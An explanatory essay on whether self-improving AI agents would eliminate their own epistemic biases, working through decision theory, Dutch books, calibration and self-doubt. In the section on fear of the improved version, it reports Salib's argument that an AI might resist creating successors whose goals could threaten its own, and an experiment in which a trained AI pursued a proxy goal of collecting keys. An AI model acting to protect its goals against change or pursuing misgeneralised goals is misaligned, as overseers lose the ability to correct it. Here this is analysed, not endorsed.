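# Will self-improving AI agents remove their own epistemic biases?

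## What does the argument claim?

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes itself or its successor more capable, then uses the added capability to do the same again. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the possibility in 1965, and much of the discussion since has been about how powerful such a system might become. Some writers expect it to become more rational as well. They think an AI that can examine and change its own workings will find and remove the flaws in its reasoning, leaving few after enough rounds.

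The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave this view its best-known form. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) makes the related claim that such systems will try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour. The pseudonymous machine-learning researcher capybaralet, who doubts the view, named it "convergent rationality" in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019).

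Both writers discuss rationality as a whole, including what an agent does with its beliefs. This report is only about whether a self-improving agent would remove its epistemic biases, which are systematic tendencies for its beliefs to miss the truth in one direction. In this literature, an agent is any system that picks the actions it expects to achieve its goal, however it is built. Words such as "want" and "believe" do not imply that the system has an inner life. As the legal scholar Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the system only needs to act as if it had such states.

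### The argument in steps

1. An agent has goals, and it chooses its actions by its beliefs about what will achieve them.
2. Biased beliefs lead it to worse actions, so it has a reason to want accurate ones.
3. It can inspect its own reasoning, and so it can find its biases.
4. It corrects the biases it finds, and the corrected agent is better at finding the rest.
5. Enough rounds of this bring the agent close to ideal rationality.

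The argument depends on three separate claims. The motive claim (steps 1 and 2) is that the agent wants accurate beliefs. The detection claim (step 3) is that it can find its biases. The convergence claim (steps 4 and 5) is that repeated correction brings it close to ideal rationality.

Omohundro says much more about why an AI would remove its irrationalities than about how it would detect them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he described an AI that examines its own structure and considers "all possible vulnerabilities". He said it will have an incentive to eliminate every irrationality in itself if that is "not too expensive in terms of resources", and that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent. He takes for granted that the agent will recognise an irrationality when it looks at one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental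 Goals*, called Omohundro's case for his AI drives intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and that description also fits his argument about removing irrationalities.

An agent can have a motive to remove a bias and still fail to detect it, so one of the argument's claims can hold while another fails. For example, an agent that plans building work might estimate every job at about four-fifths of the time it will need. Late jobs lose it contracts, so it wants better estimates and reviews its records every month. But it blames each overrun on bad weather or a slow supplier, so it concludes that the overruns were accidents and doesn't detect its bias.

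Suppose the agent does spot the pattern and lengthens all its time estimates by a quarter. Its schedules become accurate, but its cost forecasts are as optimistic as its schedules used to be, and it keeps no records of cost. Correcting the first bias has not made it any better at finding the next one, so it does not converge.

capybaralet suspects that something like this holds in general, and offers an analogy from mathematics. Add 1 to a whole number again and again and the result grows without end, but it never reaches ω, the first of the infinite numbers that come after all the finite ones. An imperfect agent might likewise become more and more rational and stay below a limit that it could only have passed by starting beyond it. This is an analogy and no proof. capybaralet also allows that random changes, followed by selection among the results, might carry AI systems over a line that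 deliberate self-improvement would not cross.

The motive can also be too weak or missing. An agent may know about a flaw and leave it alone because the repair is not worth the effort, a possibility the philosopher Bostrom (2012) takes seriously in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some systems hardly have the motive at all. A route planner such as Google Maps, an example from a commenter on capybaralet's post, does not pursue goals in the sense that step 1 requires.

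An error can also disappear without anyone detecting it. Another commenter, dxu, imagined an agent that is fully rational except that its programmers fixed its belief that 51 is prime at a probability of 1. (51 is 3 × 17.) No evidence can change a belief held with certainty, so the agent will never find its mistake. But when it designs a successor, it has no reason to build the belief in, because it expects any competent reasoner to work out that 51 is prime. The successor then works out that 51 is not prime.

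This supports the argument, though dxu concedes that the agent is almost perfectly rational, with one small flaw added, and that agents with messier reasoning may behave differently. The result also depends on how the agent chooses its successor. If it first tested the candidates on arithmetic and marked the answers itself, it would reject exactly those that factored 51 correctly.

### What ideal rationality includes

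An ideally rational agent, in the sense that Omohundro's limit requires, has coherent probabilities, updates them on all the evidence by Bayes' rule, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

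Bayes' rule tells an agent how far to move when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before it sees the evidence. P(H | E) is the probability it should give the hypothesis afterwards. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. A doctor whose prior for a patient is 1% should move to about 9% after a positive result. A doctor who starts at 50% should move to about 91%. Both doctors calculate correctly from the same test result, but they reach very different probabilities because their priors differ.

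So following the rule does not guarantee a true belief, and it helps to distinguish three properties of beliefs. The first is coherence, which means that an agent's beliefs are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of staying dry is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. She can become coherent by changing the second figure to 30%, without learning anything about the weather.

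A forecast is more accurate the closer it is to what happens. If it rains, a 90% forecast of rain was more accurate than a 60% forecast. A common way to score accuracy is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which gives 0.01 for the first forecast and 0.16 for the second.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 70%, those forecasts were well calibrated. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

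In Omohundro's talk, self-improving agents converge on acting on some utility function and "some subjective probability distribution", updated by Bayes' rule. This end point leaves open which distribution an agent has, so an agent could reach it and still hold badly wrong beliefs if it started from a poor prior and had seen little evidence since. To conclude that self-improving agents will have accurate beliefs, one would also need to show that coherent beliefs will become accurate.

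### What counts as a bias

A belief can be wrong without being biased. The building planner is biased because its estimates are a fifth too short on average. If its errors were as large but fell evenly on both sides of the truth, they would be random error and would cancel when averaged over many jobs. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, because the average of a thousand estimates that are each a fifth too short is also a fifth too short.

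Missing information is a different problem. If a bridge closed this morning and nobody told the planner, its estimate for a job across the river will be wrong, but it may well be the best estimate anyone could make from the information the planner had. Improving the planner's reasoning won't correct the estimate, because the planner still won't have the information that the bridge is closed.

A bad prior is harder to separate from a bias. Suppose the planner is working on its first timber tower and assumes that such towers take about 30 weeks to build, when they really take 60. Its reasoning from that assumption may be faultless, and data from finished towers will tend to correct the estimate if the prior left some room for doubt. But if an agent's priors lean the same way on question after question, they will produce a bias, and an agent that checks only whether it has updated correctly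 won't detect it.

An agent may also use heuristics, rules of thumb that it keeps because they save effort. The planner might count every month as 30 days. Over a year that loses five days, always in the same direction, so the shortcut has the same effect as a small bias. But the planner could know about the error and still keep the shortcut, because using exact dates would take more effort than the five days are worth. An agent that has finished correcting itself might therefore deliberately keep some slightly slanted beliefs. The argument is undermined only if the agent keeps biases that it would remove if it could detect them.

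### The forms self-improvement can take

Self-improvement is any process by which an agent makes itself or its successor more capable. An agent might edit its own code, for example by replacing a slow search procedure with a faster one. It might retrain on its own output. For example, a language model writes many answers to a set of problems, some procedure selects the good ones, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make similar answers more likely. Or the agent might design a successor, a separate system that takes over the work. Salib treats retraining as one way for an AI to alter its own code, and distinguishes this from building a second system that exists alongside the first.

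How much an agent must be able to detect depends on the route. To edit out a bias by hand, it has to know where in its code the bias comes from. Retraining requires much less understanding, since the agent only has to tell better answers from worse ones and the training procedure makes the changes. With a successor, comparing results may be enough. On every route, though, something has to judge whether the new version is better than the old. If the agent does this itself, the judgement is its self-evaluation, and any bias in it can pass into whatever the agent approves. Because a change may therefore not be an improvement, the more neutral term "self-modification" is used for any change an agent makes to itself.

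An agent could also want accurate beliefs without wanting to improve itself. Salib argues that many AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable system might not share their goals and could threaten them in the way that advanced AI is said to threaten people. If he is right, the motive claim could be true of an agent that still declines some of the more powerful ways to make its beliefs accurate.

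### Why it matters for conflict

Much of the interest in the argument comes from the prospect that AI systems might fight one another. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some division of the stakes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) sorted explanations for why wars still happen into three types. Leaders may be irrational, with biases that make them neglect the losses from war or misunderstand how their actions will lead to it. They may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Or they may be rational, take the losses into account, and still fight.

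If self-improving agents remove their own biases, bias should not lead capable AI systems to misjudge each other and fight. That would remove only one familiar cause of war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists causes that could remain between fully rational artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broad abilities at or above the human level). They may have private information that they have reason to hide, be unable to commit to a peace that both would prefer, or commit to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

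A dispute between two AI agents, A and B, can test the argument. Both claim a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes the prize, and the fight costs each agent 10. Each has a 50% chance of winning but believes its chance is 70%. Assume for now that both have seen the same evidence, so their overconfidence comes from bias rather than private information. Their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, which scholars of war call mutual optimism.

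A gives itself a 70% chance and B 30%, while B does the reverse. Each agent's beliefs are internally consistent, so checking them against one another would not reveal the error. To correct the error, A has to want an accurate estimate of the odds, discover that its own estimate is too high, and lower it all the way to 50%.

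## Why would an agent want to remove its own biases?

A biased belief harms an agent when it leads to a worse choice. Suppose agents A and B are in a dispute over a prize worth 100, and A can settle for half. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize in a fight, and it would lose 10 by fighting whatever the outcome. It therefore expects to gain 60 from a fight and refuses to settle. But its true chance of winning is 50%, so a fight is worth only 40 to it. A's overconfidence leaves it 10 worse off on average, and will do so again in every similar dispute.

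Omohundro thinks that a self-improving system has more reason to deal with its own irrationalities than any firm or animal has had. In a market, competitors look for a firm's irrationalities and profit from them, and the losses push the firm to behave more rationally. Natural selection works similarly, because competing species exploit each other's mistakes. But both pressures act only on behaviour that a competitor is currently exploiting. Birds on an island without predators, for example, gain nothing from being wary, so they are helpless if rats arrive. An AI that examines its own structure can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and repair those that don't take too many resources to fix.

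Correcting a bias also has lasting benefits. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes a similar point about more efficient procedures: a system has to discover and install one only once, and then benefits for the rest of its life. If A knew about its overconfidence and expected a hundred more disputes like this one, a correction would save it about 1,000.

### How incoherence loses money

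Omohundro's simplest example of an irrationality is a circle of preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next. She is open to exploitation, in Omohundro's terms, because she can spend time and energy without ending up anywhere better by her own standards.

Beliefs can have the same weakness. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable given the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60 to this agent, and so is a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities added up to 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would buy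 both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the probabilities add up to exactly 1.

An agent can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 every morning and no rain 0.1. Tickets on both outcomes together cost her 1 and return 1, so the bookmaker can't build a Dutch book against her. If he sells her only the rain ticket, though, she pays 0.90 for something worth 0.30 on average. Exploiting an incoherent agent takes only arithmetic, but to exploit this forecaster he has to know the weather better than she does, and he still loses money on days when it rains.

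A and B are in her position, coherent but overconfident. A bookmaker could sell each agent a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if that agent wins. He would take in 1.40 and pay out 1, whoever won. Yet neither agent would be certain to lose, because either ticket could win. Wanting to avoid Dutch books therefore gives an agent a motive to be coherent, but A is already coherent, so its motive to correct its estimate has to come from the bad decisions that the estimate causes.

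### How strong the motive is in practice

Bostrom agrees that better reasoning generally helps an agent achieve its goals, so he expects many kinds of agent to seek it. But he does not think Dutch books give an agent a strong general reason to remove every incoherence. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet as a rule, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of finding and removing them.

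Knowledge also takes time to acquire and memory to store, and an agent that can rely on expert advice may need little of its own. Bostrom's example of a creature that economises on thought is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He adds that, in the standard models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. The building planner, for example, might have no reason to correct false beliefs about the heights of mountains in Peru.

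Bostrom argues that an agent would have a very strong motive to improve its reasoning if its goals had almost no upper limit and it had a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future by its own preferences. Most agents are not in that situation. He also allows that an agent may have strategic reasons to remain ignorant, for example when others can see what it believes.

Organisations show how an exploitable pattern can survive under heavy competition. Suppose three directors on a company board are choosing a site for a factory. The first ranks the sites north, east, south; the second ranks them east, south, north; and the third ranks them south, north, east. By majority vote, the board prefers north to east, east to south, and south to north. These preferences form a circle, as in Omohundro's example of the cities, and a landowner could in principle lead the board round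 it and charge a fee for every change of mind. Real boards still vote by majority. To exploit this one, a landowner would have to know how each director ranks the sites, control all three sites, and hope that nobody noticed the board had come back to where it started.

There are also much easier ways to exploit an agent than through inconsistencies in its beliefs. Even if the agent is perfectly coherent, a fraudster can lie to it, a trader who knows more about the market can profit at its expense, and an army can threaten it. An AI with limited effort to put into improving itself might get more protection from learning about finance than from making its beliefs more consistent.

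Full consistency would also take a lot of computation. To write out its beliefs in full, an agent with opinions on 300 yes-or-no questions would have to give a probability to each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for many problems, but none makes every set of beliefs easy to check. It seems more likely that capable agents will be coherent where someone is likely to exploit their incoherence or where it often spoils their plans, and less careful elsewhere.

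Even if an agent behaved like Omohundro's rational economic agent, an observer could infer little about its beliefs from that. Someone who keeps driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago may have circular preferences, or she may enjoy driving. Similarly, A might turn down the settlement because it overrates its chances. Or it might know that its chance is 50% and value not giving in at 15, which would raise the value of fighting to 55. In both cases A maximises expected utility given its beliefs and values, but it is biased only in the first.

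### Why free information is worth having

Decision theory offers a better reason to want accurate beliefs. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use a probability based on all the available evidence, when a probability based on half of it is just as correct relative to that half. In 1967 I. J. Good answered by proving that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. It expects to do better if some possible result would change its choice.

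Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a version of this result in the 1920s but left it unpublished, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved another version in 1954.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Call the available acts a and the possible results of the observation e. If the agent chooses now, it has to pick one act that will serve whatever the result would have been. The best it can expect is

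max over a of [ Σ over e of P(e) × EU(a | e) ],

where EU(a | e) is the expected utility of the act once the agent knows the result, and Σ means that the terms are added up over all the results. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each result separately, and it can expect

Σ over e of P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

The second figure cannot be smaller than the first, because an agent that looks can still pick the same act after every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy can't do worse, because the government can still choose the same regime for every state.

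Good also applied the theorem to evidence that an agent already has, a case close to self-examination. He treated that evidence as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation. So if the building planner can look through its old schedules with almost no time or effort, it has a reason to do so before it makes its next estimate.

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions that the philosopher Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*, among others. One is that the observation must not disturb the thing that the agent cares about. Skyrms describes a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check, so it can't be used later. The observation must also be "free", which, as Ahmed and Salow explain, means that it takes no money or time and doesn't make the agent miss other opportunities.

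Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives cases in which learning the answer leaves you worse off. A reader who wants the suspense of a crime novel should refuse to look at a plot summary, even a free one. In another case, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no reason to favour either, and has put a dollar in that box. If you choose without further information, you can expect to get the dollar. Now suppose someone hands you a 90% reliable note naming the box with the dollar. If you read the note, you will follow it, and you can then expect only 90 cents.

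Such cases are unusual. A more serious difficulty for self-correction is that the agent must be certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him learn the opposite of whatever he observes. This prisoner has no reason to look at anything. An agent that suspects itself of bias has a milder form of his problem. If the building planner knew it would blame every overrun on the weather, it would have less reason to read its old schedules.

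Skyrms also shows that the theorem can cover an agent that makes no outside observation and only thinks, provided that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. Roughly, this means that if the agent supposes it will end up giving a claim a probability of 0.8, it gives the claim 0.8 on that supposition. The agent's current probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

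Suppose A can foresee that a procedure for rewriting its reasoning would lower its estimate from 70% to 50%. A must either adopt the lower estimate at once or see the rewrite as something like the worm, because it can't regard the rewrite as learning and still stay at 70%. An agent that expects its own probabilities to be more accurate than any specific alternative, a property called immodesty, will take the second view. Good's reasoning therefore gives A a motive to run tests whose results it can't predict, but no motive to accept a correction that it foresees and doesn't already believe.

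Ahmed and Salow raise a different problem, which concerns imprecise observation. Suppose an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance tells you the direction only to within one step. If the hand is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so you now think an odd number more likely, though the true number is even. If the true number is odd, you will think an even number more likely. Suppose also that you can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or 60 cents for the same bet on even. Without looking, you would buy neither bet. If you look, you will always buy the losing one, so you would do better not to look.

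The example works only if you can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence you have received. Otherwise you could work back from the three numbers to the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is possible, and Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the theorem would hold on a rival account of the clock. But an agent's view of its own workings may be as imprecise as a glance at the clock, in which case the theorem would not guarantee that looking inward is worthwhile, even when it is free. Outside such special cases, free evidence is worth having, and this supports the motive claim better than Dutch books do.

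### What a biased agent will pay for a check

Checks usually take time or other resources, so the agent must use its current beliefs to judge how much they are worth. Ahmed and Salow note that Good's theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation, calculated from the agent's probabilities before it sees the result. If those probabilities are biased, the agent's estimate of the gain will be wrong too.

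Suppose A can buy a perfect test of who would win the fight. Only A will see the result, and the settlement of 50 will stay open until A has seen it. If the test finds that A would win, A will fight and end up with 90. If it finds that A would lose, A will settle for 50. A thinks the good result has a 70% chance, so with the test it expects

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78.

Without the test it would fight, and expects 60. By its own lights, then, the test is worth 18. But the good result really has a 50% chance, so with the test A would get

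0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70

on average, and without it A would fight and get 40. The test is truly worth 30. If the price is 20, A will decline it, go to war, and be 10 worse off on average than if it had paid.

The problem gets worse as the bias grows. The table shows what A would pay at different levels of confidence when its real chance of winning is always 50%.

| A's belief that it would win | What A thinks the test is worth | What the test is truly worth to A |
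|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 18 | 30 |
| 80% | 12 | 30 |
| 90% | 6 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

An accurate agent would settle without the test, so the test is worth 20 to it, purely as information. The test is worth another 10 to an agent overconfident enough to fight, because it also prevents some fights the agent should never have chosen. But the surer A is of winning, the less likely it thinks the test is to change its mind, and the less it values the test. If A were 100% sure, it would place no value on the test. Small errors do less harm, and can even make A overvalue the test. If A put its chance of winning at 55%, it would settle without the test, and would value the test at 22, slightly more than the 20 it is worth.

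Omohundro could reply that checks will take an advanced AI few resources. A does buy the test at any price below 18, and a system that can run thousands of simulations with little compute will run many such tests. This is a good reply where a reliable test takes few resources. But the odds in a real fight may be much harder to test, because the best evidence is often the fight itself. And when the agent decides whether a correction would take too many resources, as Omohundro's condition requires, it may be relying on the belief that needs correcting.

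### Biases worth keeping

An agent may also keep a bias because being accurate would take too many resources, as the planner might when it counts every month as 30 days. Cognitive scientists use the term "resource rationality" for making the best use of limited time, memory and computing power. By that standard, the planner should keep its rule of thumb if a full survey of a building site costs it 500 and would save it 300 in penalties. In Omohundro's later account, which allows for such biases, a sufficiently powerful system should come close to the best behaviour "for its level of resources" and become more rational as its resources grow.

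Shortage of data can have the same effect. When an agent estimates a quantity from a sample, its average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Variance is how much the agent's estimate would differ from sample to sample. A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one if it reduces variance enough, which statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off.

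Suppose the planner's firm starts to build schools, and the time a school takes has a standard deviation of 12 weeks, or a variance of 144. The planner could estimate the average time from the schools finished so far. This estimate is unbiased, but it is unreliable with only a few schools. The planner could instead use the midpoint between this estimate and the firm's long-run average for all buildings. Schools take 6 weeks longer than the long-run average, so the midpoint will be 3 weeks too short on average. But its standard deviation is half that of the first estimate, so its variance is a quarter as large.

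| Schools finished | Average squared error, schools only | Average squared error, midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 21 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 48 | 3 | 9.75 |

The biased method is much better with three schools on record. With twelve, the two methods do equally well, and with more than twelve, the planner should drop the long-run average and use only the schools on record.

An ideally rational agent does something similar when it combines a prior with a little evidence. Its estimates for schools and hospitals both lean towards what it expected before. This is an epistemic bias only if the estimates keep missing the truth in the same direction.

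A defender of the argument can therefore accept the whole objection about costs. As an agent gains data and computing power, fewer biases will be worth keeping, and the only ones left will be those whose removal would do more harm than good. The agent can also allow for a known bias, for instance by ordering a full survey when a contract is unusually large. But to do this it has to know how big the bias is. A planner that thinks its rule of thumb is off by 1%, when it is really off by 20%, will keep using the rule long after a survey would have paid for itself.

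### Fear of the improved version

Salib objects that an AI might refuse to improve itself for fear of the result. This objection does not depend on accuracy having drawbacks. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and realises its mistake when the new system starts to take apart the first one's hardware. Giving the new system the same goal would not necessarily help, because if each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete and the new one will be stronger.

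Retraining carries a similar risk, because a system may learn a goal that only correlated with success during training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key the AI collected let it open another chest. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. If an AI retrained itself, its successor's goals might shift in the same way.

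Omohundro saw part of this danger. He expects a system to be very careful about changing itself, because a small change to its goals could make it act against its present aims for the rest of its existence. He predicts that it will first study itself and write down its goals explicitly. Salib doubts that systems like today's will be able to do this, because the goals they learn in training are spread across billions of parameters, and an AI may be no better than its human developers at reading them.

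Salib considers several ways self-improvement might go ahead anyway. An AI might learn how to give its own goals to a stronger system, which would remove the danger to itself. It might fail to notice the danger, though he thinks this unlikely, because noticing it takes less skill than designing a better AI. It might improve only its hardware, which he considers limited and fairly low-risk. Or it might feel forced to improve because its rivals were doing so. He suggests that AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can, for example by showing one another their code. Human developers may also keep building stronger systems, whatever the AIs prefer.

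The objection is weaker for biases than for self-improvement in general, because an agent can often correct a belief without becoming a different agent. The planner that adds a quarter to its time estimates keeps the same goals, and A can learn the result of a test without changing its code. Salib's argument applies mainly to retraining and building successors. But those methods require the least understanding, so an agent too cautious to use them would have to find out for itself where its reasoning goes wrong.

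## Can an agent find a bias that its own checks share?

Suppose the building planner has drawn 1,000 conclusions from its old schedules, and 200 of those conclusions are wrong. It reviews all 1,000 twice. If each review catches 90% of the remaining errors, whatever their cause, 20 errors are left after the first review and 2 after the second.

That sum assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the planner's. But the planner is its own reviewer, and half of its errors come from its habit of blaming overruns on the weather. When it rereads a conclusion that blames the weather, it finds the explanation convincing again. The review still catches 90 of the other 100 errors but none of the 100 caused by this habit, so 110 remain.

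| Reviews completed | Errors left if the review is independent | Errors left if the review shares the cause of half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 110 |
| 2 | 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 100.1 |

The planner never gets below 100 errors, however often it repeats the review. A more careful review would hardly help, because even if it caught 99% of the other errors, the first pass would leave 101.

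The reviews catch 90 errors, then 9, then about 1, and the planner could reasonably infer that almost none are left. Independent reviews would catch 180, then 18, then about 2. Both counts fall by 90% each time, so the planner can't tell from the rate of decline whether it has no errors left or 100.

A biased review may still catch some of the errors the bias causes. If each pass had an independent 10% chance of catching each weather error, twenty passes would reduce the 100 errors to about 12. But a reviewer that repeats the same reasoning will tend to miss the same errors. Experiments are needed to measure how much real reasoners' checks share their biases. An agent might also fail to see its own bias for more general reasons, some of which apply even if it reasons flawlessly from its beliefs.

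### Why a biased estimate looks accurate from the inside

Agent A believes it has a 70% chance of winning its fight with B, when the true chance is 50%. It could try to check this estimate by working out its expected Brier score, the statisticians' name for the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. If an agent believes that an event has probability p, the score it expects for a forecast of q is

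p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the agent always expects the best score from the probability it already holds. A compares its own forecast with that of a rival who says 50%:

| Forecast that A will win | Score A expects | True average score |
|---|---|---|
| A's 70% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| The rival's 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

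A concludes that the rival is less accurate, though the rival is exactly right. A makes no mistake in the calculation, but it uses its own 70% to work out how well a forecast of 70% will do.

This is immodesty, the property that gave A a reason to resist a correction it could foresee. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis called a method of reasoning immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival method is more accurate. He thought it would be unreasonable to adopt any other kind, because if you trusted a method that rated a rival as more accurate, you ought to switch to the rival. He compared such a method to a consumer magazine that recommends a different consumer magazine.

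But Lewis also warned that "Immodesty is too easy to come by." He considered a family of methods for predicting from past frequencies and found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one of them was immodest. In some cases it was the method that treats the observed frequency as the probability of the next outcome. Anyone who used it after seeing a coin land heads once would be certain of heads on the next toss. Since nobody should reason like that, he suggested reconsidering the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

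A different measure would not help A. If A used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, it would expect an average gap of 0.42 for its forecast of 70% and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so it would conclude that it should become certain of victory. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that an agent expects its best score from the probability it actually holds and has no reason to exaggerate. Any such rule will make a coherent agent immodest, whether its beliefs are accurate or not.

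An immodest agent can still learn. A can't think that the specific forecast of 50% is better than its own, but it can think that someone with more evidence will be more accurate. For example, A expects that a forecaster who had already seen the result of the fight would score 0. So A can value an outside test highly even though it can't find its error by asking itself how accurate it is.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated

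An agent can learn little from a single forecast, but with a long record it might hope to detect a bias by checking its calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) showed that ideal rationality hinders this check.

He considered a forecaster who each day gives a probability of rain for the next day, and who learns each result before making the next forecast. If the forecaster's probabilities are coherent, he must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run, so that it rains on about 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance of rain. He must also be certain that his average forecast will match the frequency of rain on Mondays, on days that follow a storm, or on any other endless series of days that he picks without knowing their weather in advance.

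The proof uses the gap between each day's result, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and the forecast probability of rain. Whatever the forecaster already knows, he expects the next gap to be zero on average, because otherwise he would have given a different forecast. By his own probabilities, the average gap therefore approaches zero over a long enough run.

Suppose that every evening he also names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Over 100 days, the maximum exceeds his figure 80 times. By his own probabilities, this is like getting 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of at least that many is less than one in a billion. An onlooker would say that his forecasts are too low. But he can't coherently agree, because his figure for tomorrow already accounts for everything he knows, including those 100 days. If he adds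 two degrees to correct for his record, he admits that the original figure wasn't what he believed. Dawid concluded that adjusting one's forecasts like this is incoherent.

Under the theorem, a coherent forecaster can still learn. If his prior had allowed for an unusually warm season, his figures would have risen during the 100 days and the misses would have become rarer. But if his prior rules out the pattern that occurs, he can correct his probabilities only by departing from that prior, which coherence forbids.

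Dawid argued that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a hospital treats a statistical system for diagnosing patients, which it uses only while the predictions seem to work and modifies or replaces when they don't. He accepted that this was incoherent and was not guaranteed to improve their forecasts. If he is right, an agent that reached Omohundro's end point would have given up a means of correction that a less coherent agent still has, so it would do well only if its prior had been good enough from the start.

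The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, doubted that anyone is in this position. To have the probabilities the theorem requires, a forecaster would need to list everything he might ever learn, including meteorological theories not yet published, and decide in advance how he would respond to each. No person can do this, and it is hard to see how an AI could do it in full. A real agent with a bad record can therefore suspect that its probabilities are a poor approximation of the ones it should have.

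Dawid also wondered whether a prior could monitor its own calibration and adjust itself while remaining coherent. He doubted it, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists.

### Why a faculty cannot vouch for itself

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, but an agent may grade its past conclusions without checking the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who tests evidence that he is unreliable by reviewing his past diagnoses and counting each one as correct if he is confident in it. Suppose he made 100 diagnoses and 60 were right. If he is confident in all of them, he scores himself 100 out of 100 and concludes that the evidence against him was misleading.

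Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The doctor would have reached the same result whether he had been right 100 times or 20. He can learn about his reliability from a review only if it could have shown that he was unreliable.

Bootstrapping is one form of epistemic circularity, in which an agent relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is trustworthy. The best-known example is David Hume's problem of induction. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. It has worked well so far, but concluding from this that it will keep working uses induction again. Lipton points out in *Tracking Track Records* that the circularity also blocks the opposite conclusion. Hume did not argue that induction is generally unreliable, because he would have needed an inductive argument to show it. An agent that uses its own reasoning to judge that reasoning as a whole faces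 the same problem, whether it is trying to show that the reasoning is reliable or that it is unreliable.

An agent can still find many errors on its own. If the planner estimates a job at 30 weeks from the drawings and 40 weeks from the task list, it can tell that at least one estimate is wrong. The estimates differ because they come from two partly separate ways of reasoning, which the bias has affected differently. The doctor's method fails because it has no second source. Self-examination can expose a bias only if some part of the agent is free of that bias and the agent consults that part on the right question.

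### How an agent could learn of its bias

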